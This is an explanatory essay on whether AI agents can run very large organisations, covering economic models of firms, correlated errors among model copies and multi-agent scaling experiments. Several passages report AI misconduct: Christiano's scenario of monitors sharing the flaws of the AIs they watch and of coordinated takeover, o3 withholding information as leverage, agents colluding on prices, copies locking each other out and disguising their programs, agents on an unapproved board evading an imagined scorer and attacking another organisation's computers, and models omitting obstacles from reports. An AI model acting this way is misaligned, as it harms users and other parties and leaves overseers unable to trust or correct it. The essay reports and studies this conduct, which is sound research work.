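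That advantage fades as the copies work. After a month, one of them knows the customs officers at a port and another knows which warehouse has an unreliable cold store. A shared memory lets each look up what the other has learned, but an agent planning a vaccine delivery has to think of asking about the cold store. Limited attention therefore remains a problem even when no message loses any content. Patel proposes buying more attention by running the AI chief executive on more chips, and suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on them. This would be a real change from Williamson's firm, where the person at the top has a fixed number of hours.

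Perfect transmission may not even be desirable. In a footnote, Patel suggests that AIs might do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters in it.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because no planner can gather the knowledge it needs. Much of that knowledge is local, fleeting or hard to put into words. One of his examples was knowing which cargo ships would otherwise travel empty or half full. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI changes this and covers the information loss that Dai's argument leaves out.

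The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who can't do business with each other without headquarters. Suppose each manager works at a depot. The parties first agree on who owns the depots, and whoever owns a depot decides how to use it. Each party then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as getting to know a neighbourhood. Finally, they share the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join the business.

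Which arrangement works better depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier $\lambda$ is the factor by which the value of a manager's effort rises when headquarters directs both depots together. Local autonomy $\alpha$ is the share of that effort's single-depot value that the manager could still realise without headquarters.

Let $v$ be the value of a little extra effort when a manager works with headquarters and one depot, and $V$ its value when all three parties work together. Three parties can join in six orders. A manager joins after both of the others in two of them, directly after headquarters alone in one, and before headquarters in three. In those last three orders, the manager's effort is worth $\alpha v$ if the manager owns the depot and nothing otherwise. The manager's reward for extra effort is therefore

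$$\frac{V}{3}+\frac{\lambda v}{6} \quad\text{if headquarters owns both depots, and}\quad \frac{V}{3}+\frac{v}{6}+\frac{\alpha v}{2} \quad\text{if each manager owns one.}$$

The first is larger when

$$\lambda > 1+3\alpha.$$

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns both depots. So if this condition holds, everyone tries harder under central ownership, and the business as a whole earns more. With $\alpha=0.2$, the multiplier has to exceed 1.6, so coordination must make a manager's effort over 60% more valuable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the business can also earn more under central ownership at a lower multiplier if headquarters' effort matters enough.

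Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where each depot is useless without knowledge that only its manager has and can't pass on. Headquarters and one manager then gain nothing from owning the second depot, so the coordination multiplier no longer matters and local ownership is always better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can turn much of this knowledge into data by learning from sources such as sales records, transcripts and vehicle sensors. Once the knowledge can move to headquarters along with the depot, the condition $\lambda>1+3\alpha$ applies again.

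Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. With $N$ similar depots, of which it can handle only $K$, central ownership is better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

For 300 depots and $\alpha=0.2$, the multiplier must exceed 12 if headquarters can handle 30 depots, 2.4 if it can handle 150, and 1.2 if it can handle them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise $K$, partly because models can read more at once. By their figures, models in 2025 could read roughly 200,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. That is still little for a large company. If 300 agents each write 200,000 tokens of notes a day, a central AI that reads a million at a time needs 60 readings. It may miss a conflict between two agents if it reads their notes separately. It could read summaries instead, but these can leave out the detail that reveals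 the conflict.

In the model, Dai's assumption would remove one reason for local ownership. The $3\alpha$ in the condition is there because self-interested managers need a reason to make an effort, whereas an aligned AI would make the effort without owning anything. Local decisions would still make sense wherever knowledge can't be passed to headquarters or headquarters can't keep up. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ for a real company, so the model predicts the direction of change but not its size.

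Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence of centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of their sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across industries, companies that invested heavily in information technology grew, mostly in sales rather than staff.

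The two company cases are more informative than the market shares. The staff were still human, with the same motives as before, so better information alone was enough to move decisions to the centre. Market shares don't show who makes decisions within a company, and they can rise for other reasons, possibly including private equity firms buying and combining small businesses. There is little evidence about AI itself. When the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop, the shop didn't make a profit.

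Several forces still favour local decisions. AI systems learn most from common situations and can fail in rare ones. An agent at a flooded crossroads may have to choose a route before headquarters can answer, and a rover on Mars has to act alone because signals take minutes to arrive. Laws may require a licensed pilot or physician to decide, and people may prefer a human judge. Also, if every van carried a copy of everything headquarters knows, its agent could make many decisions on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this but expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend strongly on one another. They expect the exceptions to shrink as AI improves, though not necessarily steadily.

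### Copies make the same mistakes

A large human workforce has an advantage that copies lack, which is that many of its mistakes cancel out. Suppose 300 managers each forecast demand in areas of equal size, and each forecast is typically off by 20%. If their errors are independent, the error in the total is only about 1.2%, because some managers guess too high and others too low. In general, if one forecast has a typical error $\sigma$ and any two errors have the correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ forecasts has a typical error of

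$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the error in the total is about 14%, and hiring more forecasters barely reduces it. People's errors are correlated too, since a whole industry can fail to foresee a recession. But copies of one model share their training and blind spots, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of 300 people with different careers.

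Shared motives could be more dangerous than shared errors. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk by Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, describes a world in which AIs run warehouses, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. If one AI misbehaves, others stop it or alert people. But if developers train all the most capable systems in similar ways, the monitors may have the same flaw as the systems they monitor. That would be a failure of the upper link, because people depend on the monitors to control everything else.

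Christiano compared the situation to a revolt. An AI that wants to seize power has reason to behave well as long as it expects the others to side with people, and reason to join in once it expects the others to rebel. Either pattern can be stable, so a long record of good behaviour may be little evidence of which AIs would join a revolt. A war or another shock could trigger one. Punishing small offences might also teach AIs to misbehave only when they are likely to succeed.

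Christiano called these conclusions somewhat speculative in 2023 and put their likelihood in the tens of percent. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, he estimated the risk of an AI takeover within a year as closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers proceed without precautions that slow them down. These estimates are one expert's judgements and aren't based on measurements of how often copies fail together.

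One reply is that a shared mistake is also easier to correct. A company that finds an error in its routing AI can fix the model once and update all 300 copies overnight, whereas 300 people would need retraining. This works only if someone notices the error, and monitors that are copies of the same model are likely to miss it. A company could use models from several developers instead, but it would then lose some of the shared goals and easy communication that were supposed to let it grow.

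### A planner needs an outside measure of success

Even if every agent does exactly what headquarters intends, the plan may be bad. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen describes companies as having two levels of learning. Inside a company, managers and software plan quickly, using forecasts and targets that may be wrong. Outside it, the threat of bankruptcy corrects them. This correction is slow and wasteful because bankruptcy gives a single yes-or-no result for millions or billions of decisions, but a failing company can't change that result by arguing.

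A delivery company might have its AI maximise a predicted satisfaction score. If the score stops matching what customers think, they switch to a competitor and the company loses money. If the company has absorbed all its competitors, customers have no alternative, and the score can keep rising despite the mismatch. Patel uses Branwen's argument to explain why a single company might not take over the economy, because a company that grows too large can lose touch with its market.

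Branwen also notes that tech companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables. Soviet planners lacked the computing power to run an economy that way. A lack of computing power may therefore no longer rule out much larger planned organisations, but they would still need something outside the plan to test it against. Patel suggests that a company could imitate the market by giving more money and computing power to departments that do well. Dai similarly suggested keeping separate accounts for each division and closing those that lose money. Shah worried that if each division is the only supplier in its field, the company has nothing to compare it with. The objection is therefore strong against one company running the whole economy, but much weaker against companies several times larger than today's, as long as they have rivals. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals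 had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

### Who still controls the company?

Patel makes one large exception to the claim that AI companies would have no conflicts between principals and agents. The AI chief executive would know nearly everything that happens in the company, while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing", as they do now. The chief executive could therefore have near-perfect control over the company while the shareholders have only weak control over the chief executive.

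The owners of an AI company can store every message between its agents, which no human company does with its conversations, and have other AIs read the messages. If the agents exchange internal representations instead of words, they lose less information, but people can't read the messages directly. And if the auditors are copies of the model they audit, Christiano's concern about shared flaws also applies to them.

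Even if an owner fully controls her company, people in general could still lose control of the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI rebelling. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need their work. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to take account of what ordinary people want. A company run by AIs has no workers who can strike. If enough companies are run this way, people also have less money to spend, unless someone redistributes income.

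A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would have less need to keep its citizens productive and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. People also can't count on one institution to correct another. Companies can use their profits to lobby for weaker rules. If the government redistributes those profits instead, citizens come to depend on the government, which gains power over them. A company that insists on close human oversight may also lose business to competitors that don't. All of this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked.

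The argument rests mainly on incentives and historical comparison, and the comparison with oil states has exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. An accident or a political backlash could interrupt it and give people time to respond. Shah expected competition law to stop companies from gaining too much power, and thought the dangerous case was a government that no longer answers to its people. But the protection from competition law is only as strong as people's influence over the government that enforces it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to weaken.

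If Kulveit and colleagues are right, inspecting AIs one by one could miss the problem, because each might pass. They therefore propose tracking figures for the whole economy, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised.

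## Do larger teams of AI agents stay accurate and well behaved?

Researchers can run the same team of AI agents at different sizes to see how growth affects it, which economists can't do with a company. Many such experiments have been published since 2025. Most of them test the lower link, meaning whether a team carries out the goal its operator gave it. Accuracy and conduct need separate tests, since a team can get its work right and still sabotage another team.

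### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some runs used a single agent, and the others used a team of up to four agents, organised in one of four ways. Members of an *independent* team work separately, and the final step joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* team has a lead agent that hands out the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, all members debate with one another. A *hybrid* team has a lead agent but also lets members exchange some messages directly. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

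The table shows how much a team's success rate differed from that of a single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
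| Repairing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another reads the news, and the lead agent can then combine what they find. Crafting an object in Minecraft can't be divided this way. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object in three turns. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, which takes no time, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up the budget.

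Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results. According to the model, extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while coordination takes as much work as before. This is only a tendency, since a decentralised team did slightly better on the office tasks even though a single agent succeeded in 63% of them. On results not used to fit it, the model explains about 37% of the variation, though it picks the best structure in 87% of cases. The threshold also assumes equal budgets, so it doesn't apply to a company willing to pay for four times as much computing.

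The study put error amplification at 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Averaged over the tasks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, a factor of 1.18. Central checking caught errors before they reached the final answer, but it also used more computing. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19% worse than one agent.

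The strongest models in that study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. A smaller test on operating microscopes, *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), found much the same with five models and 15 tasks. One and two agents passed about equally often, although two could use up to 10,000 more tokens per test, and a third agent brought no consistent gain. Pairs failed more often by exceeding their limits on time or tool use, while single agents failed more often by skipping a required tool.

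### How many of the agents add evidence?

Some teams use extra agents as extra opinions on one question. The formula for averaging many forecasts also tells how much those opinions are worth. If the answers of $N$ agents have the correlation $\rho$, they carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 forecasters count as two.

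The correlation may itself change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assumed that it follows $\rho=cN^{-\beta}$, which gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+c\,(N-1)\,N^{-\beta}}.$$

The law is named after a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more people pull with them. $c$ sets how strongly the answers agree, and $\beta$ sets how fast the agreement fades with team size. If $\beta$ is 0, the effective number never exceeds $1/c$, however many agents join. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective number grows roughly as $N^{\beta}/c$. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to team size.

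In one experiment, copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved hard arithmetic word problems. When they debated over three rounds, the fit gave $c=0.57$ and $\beta$ close to 0. When they answered alone, it gave $c=0.43$ and $\beta=0.25$. For 30 agents, the two cases work out as

$$\frac{30}{1+0.57\times 29}\approx 1.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{30}{1+0.43\times 29\times 30^{-0.25}}\approx 4.7.$$

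| Agents | Effective number when they debate | Effective number when they answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 300 | 1.8 | 9.4 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 30 agents. When fitted to teams of up to five agents, the law predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%.

Debate reduces variety because agents conform. In the theory behind the law, each time an agent in the minority reads a majority peer's answer, it has some probability of switching to that answer. If that probability is 10% and agents read nine such peers in each of two rounds, $0.9^{18}$, or 15%, of the disagreement is left. Reading three peers in each of six rounds has the same effect, so showing each agent fewer answers per round doesn't preserve variety if the team then adds rounds.

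Debate made individual agents more accurate, but most of the gain apparently came from the agents taking a second look at their own work. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the peers' answers with answers to unrelated questions, accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose about as much as it did with the real answers.

The effective number measures variety, not accuracy, so thirty agents that agree on the right answer count as one. Part of the variety among agents working alone also comes from different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether answers were right or wrong, every setup on the arithmetic problems had a ceiling. Of the changes they tried, only mixing models from different developers raised it. Most of their models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current ones, so the values of $c$ and $\beta$ may not carry over. But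 a company can use the law with a cheap pilot of five agents to find out whether a vote among 30 copies would be worth paying for.

### Is there a best size?

Several experiments found that accuracy rises with team size and then falls. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model speak in turn, each reading everything that came before. With Qwen2.5-72B on abstract algebra, accuracy was 60.78% for two agents, 72.55% for four and 64.71% for eight. Larger teams produce longer discussions, which could have explained the fall, but the peak remained when the researchers padded all discussions to the same length. The evidence is thin, though. Each subject had only 17 questions, run three times, so the drop from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. The models are also old. The smallest ones did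 worse in teams of any size than alone.

In *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), a July press release about work with Harvard, NTT Research tells companies that agent teams have an "optimal operating range". It is based on the experiment in Pavlova and Tanaka's *Flag Game* (2026), where each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag and the agents exchange guesses in pairs. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accuracy peaked at 16 agents.

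When larger groups failed, they split into camps, while agreement on a wrong country became rarer. In one run with the French flag, a group of four had too little evidence and a group of 16 agreed on France, but a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag also has red and white vertical stripes, so some pieces of the French flag fit both. More agents meant more pieces that pointed to France, but also more support for Peru. Pavlova and Tanaka also tried to steer groups by changing single agents, which had less effect in larger groups. If the same holds for working teams, an AI that corrects one of its 300 agents will usually change little about what the others believe.

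How the agents communicated also affected their accuracy. In a version of the game where eight agents saw one another's reports, instructions on how to weigh those reports raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Pavlova and Tanaka call the game a toy model and warn against drawing conclusions from it about agents in real use, a warning the press release leaves out.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, doubled a team from 10 agents to 20. Each agent always had two tasks, and every task needed four pieces of information scattered among the team. A public directory listed who had what. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and all were instructed to maximise the total revenue. The table shows how many tasks the teams completed in 20 rounds, and how this compares with a program that always asks, answers and submits immediately.

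| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of perfect play, 10 agents | Share of perfect play, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 65% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 41% | 20% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 17% | 18% |

Six of the eight models completed a smaller share of the possible work with 20 agents than with 10, while the two that did worst with 10 improved slightly. DeepSeek-R1's results varied so much between runs that its apparent collapse is uncertain. The paper also reports a steep fall in how reliably agents submit finished tasks, but that comparison looks unsound because, for all eight models, the 20-agent figure is the number of tasks completed divided by 400, while the 10-agent figure measures something else. The rates at which agents answered requests are also doubtful,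 since every 20-agent rate is 85% of the 10-agent rate. The task counts are more reliable, and they show a moderate loss for most of these 2025 models.

A newer experiment found no peak in performance as teams grew. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. No agent was in charge. Each announced which part it would work on, shared what it learned, and merged its code into a common version. On the five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with eight, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. On one of these, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024.

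This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results because they held the computing budget constant, while Zhan and colleagues held only the time constant. Zhan and colleagues' largest team could therefore use about a thousand times as much computing as one agent. The last eightfold increase in agents raised the score by four points. The task also suits a large team because agents can write a program's thousands of parts separately and find many of their mistakes by running the code. An agent that wrongly concludes it has seen part of Peru's flag has no similar way to discover the mistake.

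Larger teams also have more trouble combining their agents' work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. As team size increased, a smaller share of code changes made it into the final version, with steep drops for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

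Anthropic had more success with 45 agents that searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and specialised. The Mythos Preview team found 266 flaws, while agents that each searched an assigned section found 21. But the team used four times as many tokens, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the assigned sections. Within those sections, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't harm the other agents' work, which is probably why the team could grow without the trouble the game builders had.

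### What gets lost in messages

In Williamson's model, losses multiply from level to level. If an order lost 3% of its intent each time one AI agent passed it to another, it would lose 14% over five hops and 26% over ten. To keep the loss over ten hops below 5%, each hop could lose only about 0.5%. The team experiments compare end results and don't track an order from agent to agent, so they don't show whether the loss per hop is 3% or whether it stays constant. If agents attached the original order to every rewritten one, a later agent could recover some of what an earlier one lost.

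Anthropic measured how much information gets lost within a single group discussion. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. The agents either didn't mention what they alone knew or didn't press the point once the others seemed to agree.

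The agents in each group ran on the same model and had the same task. Dai's argument for giant AI companies relies on agents like these, but they still lost information that would have changed the decision. The test is deliberately hard because its shared facts are misleading, so 15% isn't an estimate of the loss in ordinary work. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the rest suggests that better models lose less information.

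An agent that receives reports also has to notice when one is false. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough to expose the lies. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The two tests call for opposite corrections, because an agent that trusts others more is more likely to listen to the one colleague who knows something important, but also more likely to believe a liar.

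Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes two tests in which these models were less likely than their predecessor to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as their predecessor on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

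If the report goes to a person, such an omission weakens the upper link. If it goes to an AI that manages other agents, it weakens the lower link, and the managing AI may then report success without detecting the omission. The soil survey in Sierra Leone went on for years in much this way. Added instructions helped, which is encouraging because they are easy to add at every level of a team. But someone has to know about the omissions before writing the instruction, and a report that mentions no obstacles looks the same whether or not there were any.

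### Why good agents can make a bad team

In the game that Yadav and colleagues designed, some agents did badly for reasons that had little to do with skill. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of perfect play, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the researchers had a program answer every request automatically, o3 rose to 95%, so it knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. When it had to answer requests itself, it held information back, although sharing was free and the instructions called for cooperation. About 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a number "a great bargaining chip". A bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output. GPT-5-mini gained more from a rule to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for and submit immediately.

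A team can also do harm when no member's actions would matter on their own. Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One such program would probably do little damage, but together they flooded the system. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Agents that serve their own principals well can still leave others worse off. In a pricing game, Anthropic told three to eight agents to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Each seller could be satisfied, so checking the upper link between each seller and its agent might find nothing wrong, even though customers would pay more.

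Conflicting instructions led to more aggressive behavior. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. With every Claude model that Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised their own programs as someone else's. No user had asked for malware, so the upper link failed too, even though each agent was pursuing its assigned task. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 runs in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. But copies of the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so more capable models weren't simply more peaceful.

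Everyday tasks show a milder version of this. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tests four settings in which several people share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other people's requests, and made unsupported claims about what others wanted. A team leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget, and blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food order.

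*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by Ariel Flint and colleagues, summarised by the Danish research group NERDS (2026), provides the closest comparison between what agents choose alone and what they choose as a group. Agents met in random pairs, each picked a word, and both earned a reward if the words matched. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference their members already had, sometimes developed one although the members were neutral, and sometimes settled on the word their members liked less. The outcome was more predictable in larger groups, but the size at which it became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

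An invented example shows how a group can reverse its members' preference. Suppose that six in ten agents would report damaged goods and the others would keep quiet. Whenever two agents disagree, one gives in, and 60% of the time it is the one that would report. The number of quiet agents then goes up or down by one at each disagreement, with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of going up. By the standard formula for such a random walk, a group of $N$ that starts with $0.4N$ quiet agents ends up entirely quiet with probability

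$$\frac{1-(2/3)^{0.4N}}{1-(2/3)^{N}}.$$

This is 64% for five agents, 82% for ten, and over 99.9% for 100. Chance can still keep the majority from giving in when the group is small, but it averages out in a large group, so the slight tendency to give in decides the outcome. Interviewing the agents one at a time before they met would show that most would report the damage, but not how they behave when they disagree.

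The words agents settle on in a matching game are morally neutral, and people choose conventions in similar ways. Bad conduct can also spread among agents, as Vaid's networks of cheating agents showed. Pavlova and Tanaka describe a case in which OpenAI agents used an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity test. A few agents concluded from a paper about the test that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify solutions that didn't use the intended weakness. No such check existed, but the belief spread over the board, and the effort to evade the check helped motivate a large attack on another organisation's computers. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did.

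A dissenting agent had more influence in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues. Several agents had approved some code when another agent found a case in which it failed. They withdrew their approval, the code's author fixed the problem, and the others reviewed the code again before one of them merged it. Ethical doubts are harder to prove than a bug, but the coding agents had a step at which an objection could hold up the work, and the agents on the bulletin board apparently did not.

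## How do an AI's failures change as its tasks get longer and harder?

A single agent also has more chances to go wrong as its task gets longer. METR, a research nonprofit in California, measures this with a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

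The 27 hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human professional, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each AI agent on every task six times, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each length. The professionals are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work is easy to split up. In a typical long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as when each repair to a system reveals another fault.

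Time horizons mainly concern the lower link, because they measure whether an AI can get the software it works on into the state its user asked for.

### From 50% to stricter standards

A delivery company wouldn't give its AI a 27-hour job that fails every other time. It needs to know which jobs the AI completes 80% or 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then declines with length like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

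$$S(t)=0.5^{\,t/h},$$

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability $p$ is

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

For a 27-hour horizon, this gives $0.322\times 27 = 8.7$ hours at 80% success and $0.0145\times 27$ hours, or 23 minutes, at 99%. The chance of failure is about 2.5% per hour. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will reach 27 hours in about six months and the 99% horizon in about 22 months.

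Ord explained the constant failure rate by suggesting that a long task is a chain of steps, and that failing any one step fails the whole task. This would also mean agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. He presented the constant rate as a rough approximation and suggested looking for deviations from it.

METR's own figures show such deviations. The table compares METR's 80% horizons with those that a constant failure rate would predict. It uses values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

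| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon in METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

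All six models do worse than predicted. Their 80% horizons are four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate would make them about three times shorter. The margins of error are wide enough to include most of the predictions, but every deviation is in the same direction, which is some evidence that the gap is real. If the newest models have a similar gap, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of 2.7 to 6.8 hours at 80% success, not 8.7.

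The gap grows as the required success rate rises. METR's fitted curve has the form $1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$. If the 80% horizon is four times shorter than the 50% horizon, $\beta$ is 1 and the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter, or 16 minutes instead of 23. If the 80% horizon is ten times shorter, the 99% horizon is less than a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The time a task takes people is also a poor measure of its difficulty for AI in this range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so a company shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a 99% horizon of 5 minutes and one of 25.

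Assuming a constant failure rate underestimates success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon. It predicts 25% success at twice the horizon and 6% at four times, while a curve with a sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons gives 37% and 25%.

### Does the risk change during a task?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord himself drew that conclusion in 2026, writing that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

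Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on easy tasks and 5 hours on hard ones, and half of the tasks at every length are hard. Its success rate is 93% on one-hour tasks, so it seems to fail at a rate of about 7% per hour. Its success rate falls only from 46.7% on 20-hour tasks to 45.9% on 21-hour tasks, which looks like a failure rate of 1.5% per hour. This apparent rate is lower even though the risk stays constant during each task. The agent fails nearly all the hard 20-hour tasks, so over 90% of its successes at that length are on easy ones, where its failure rate is low.

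METR's data show how much success rates can differ between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who expected a 50% chance of success on each task would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

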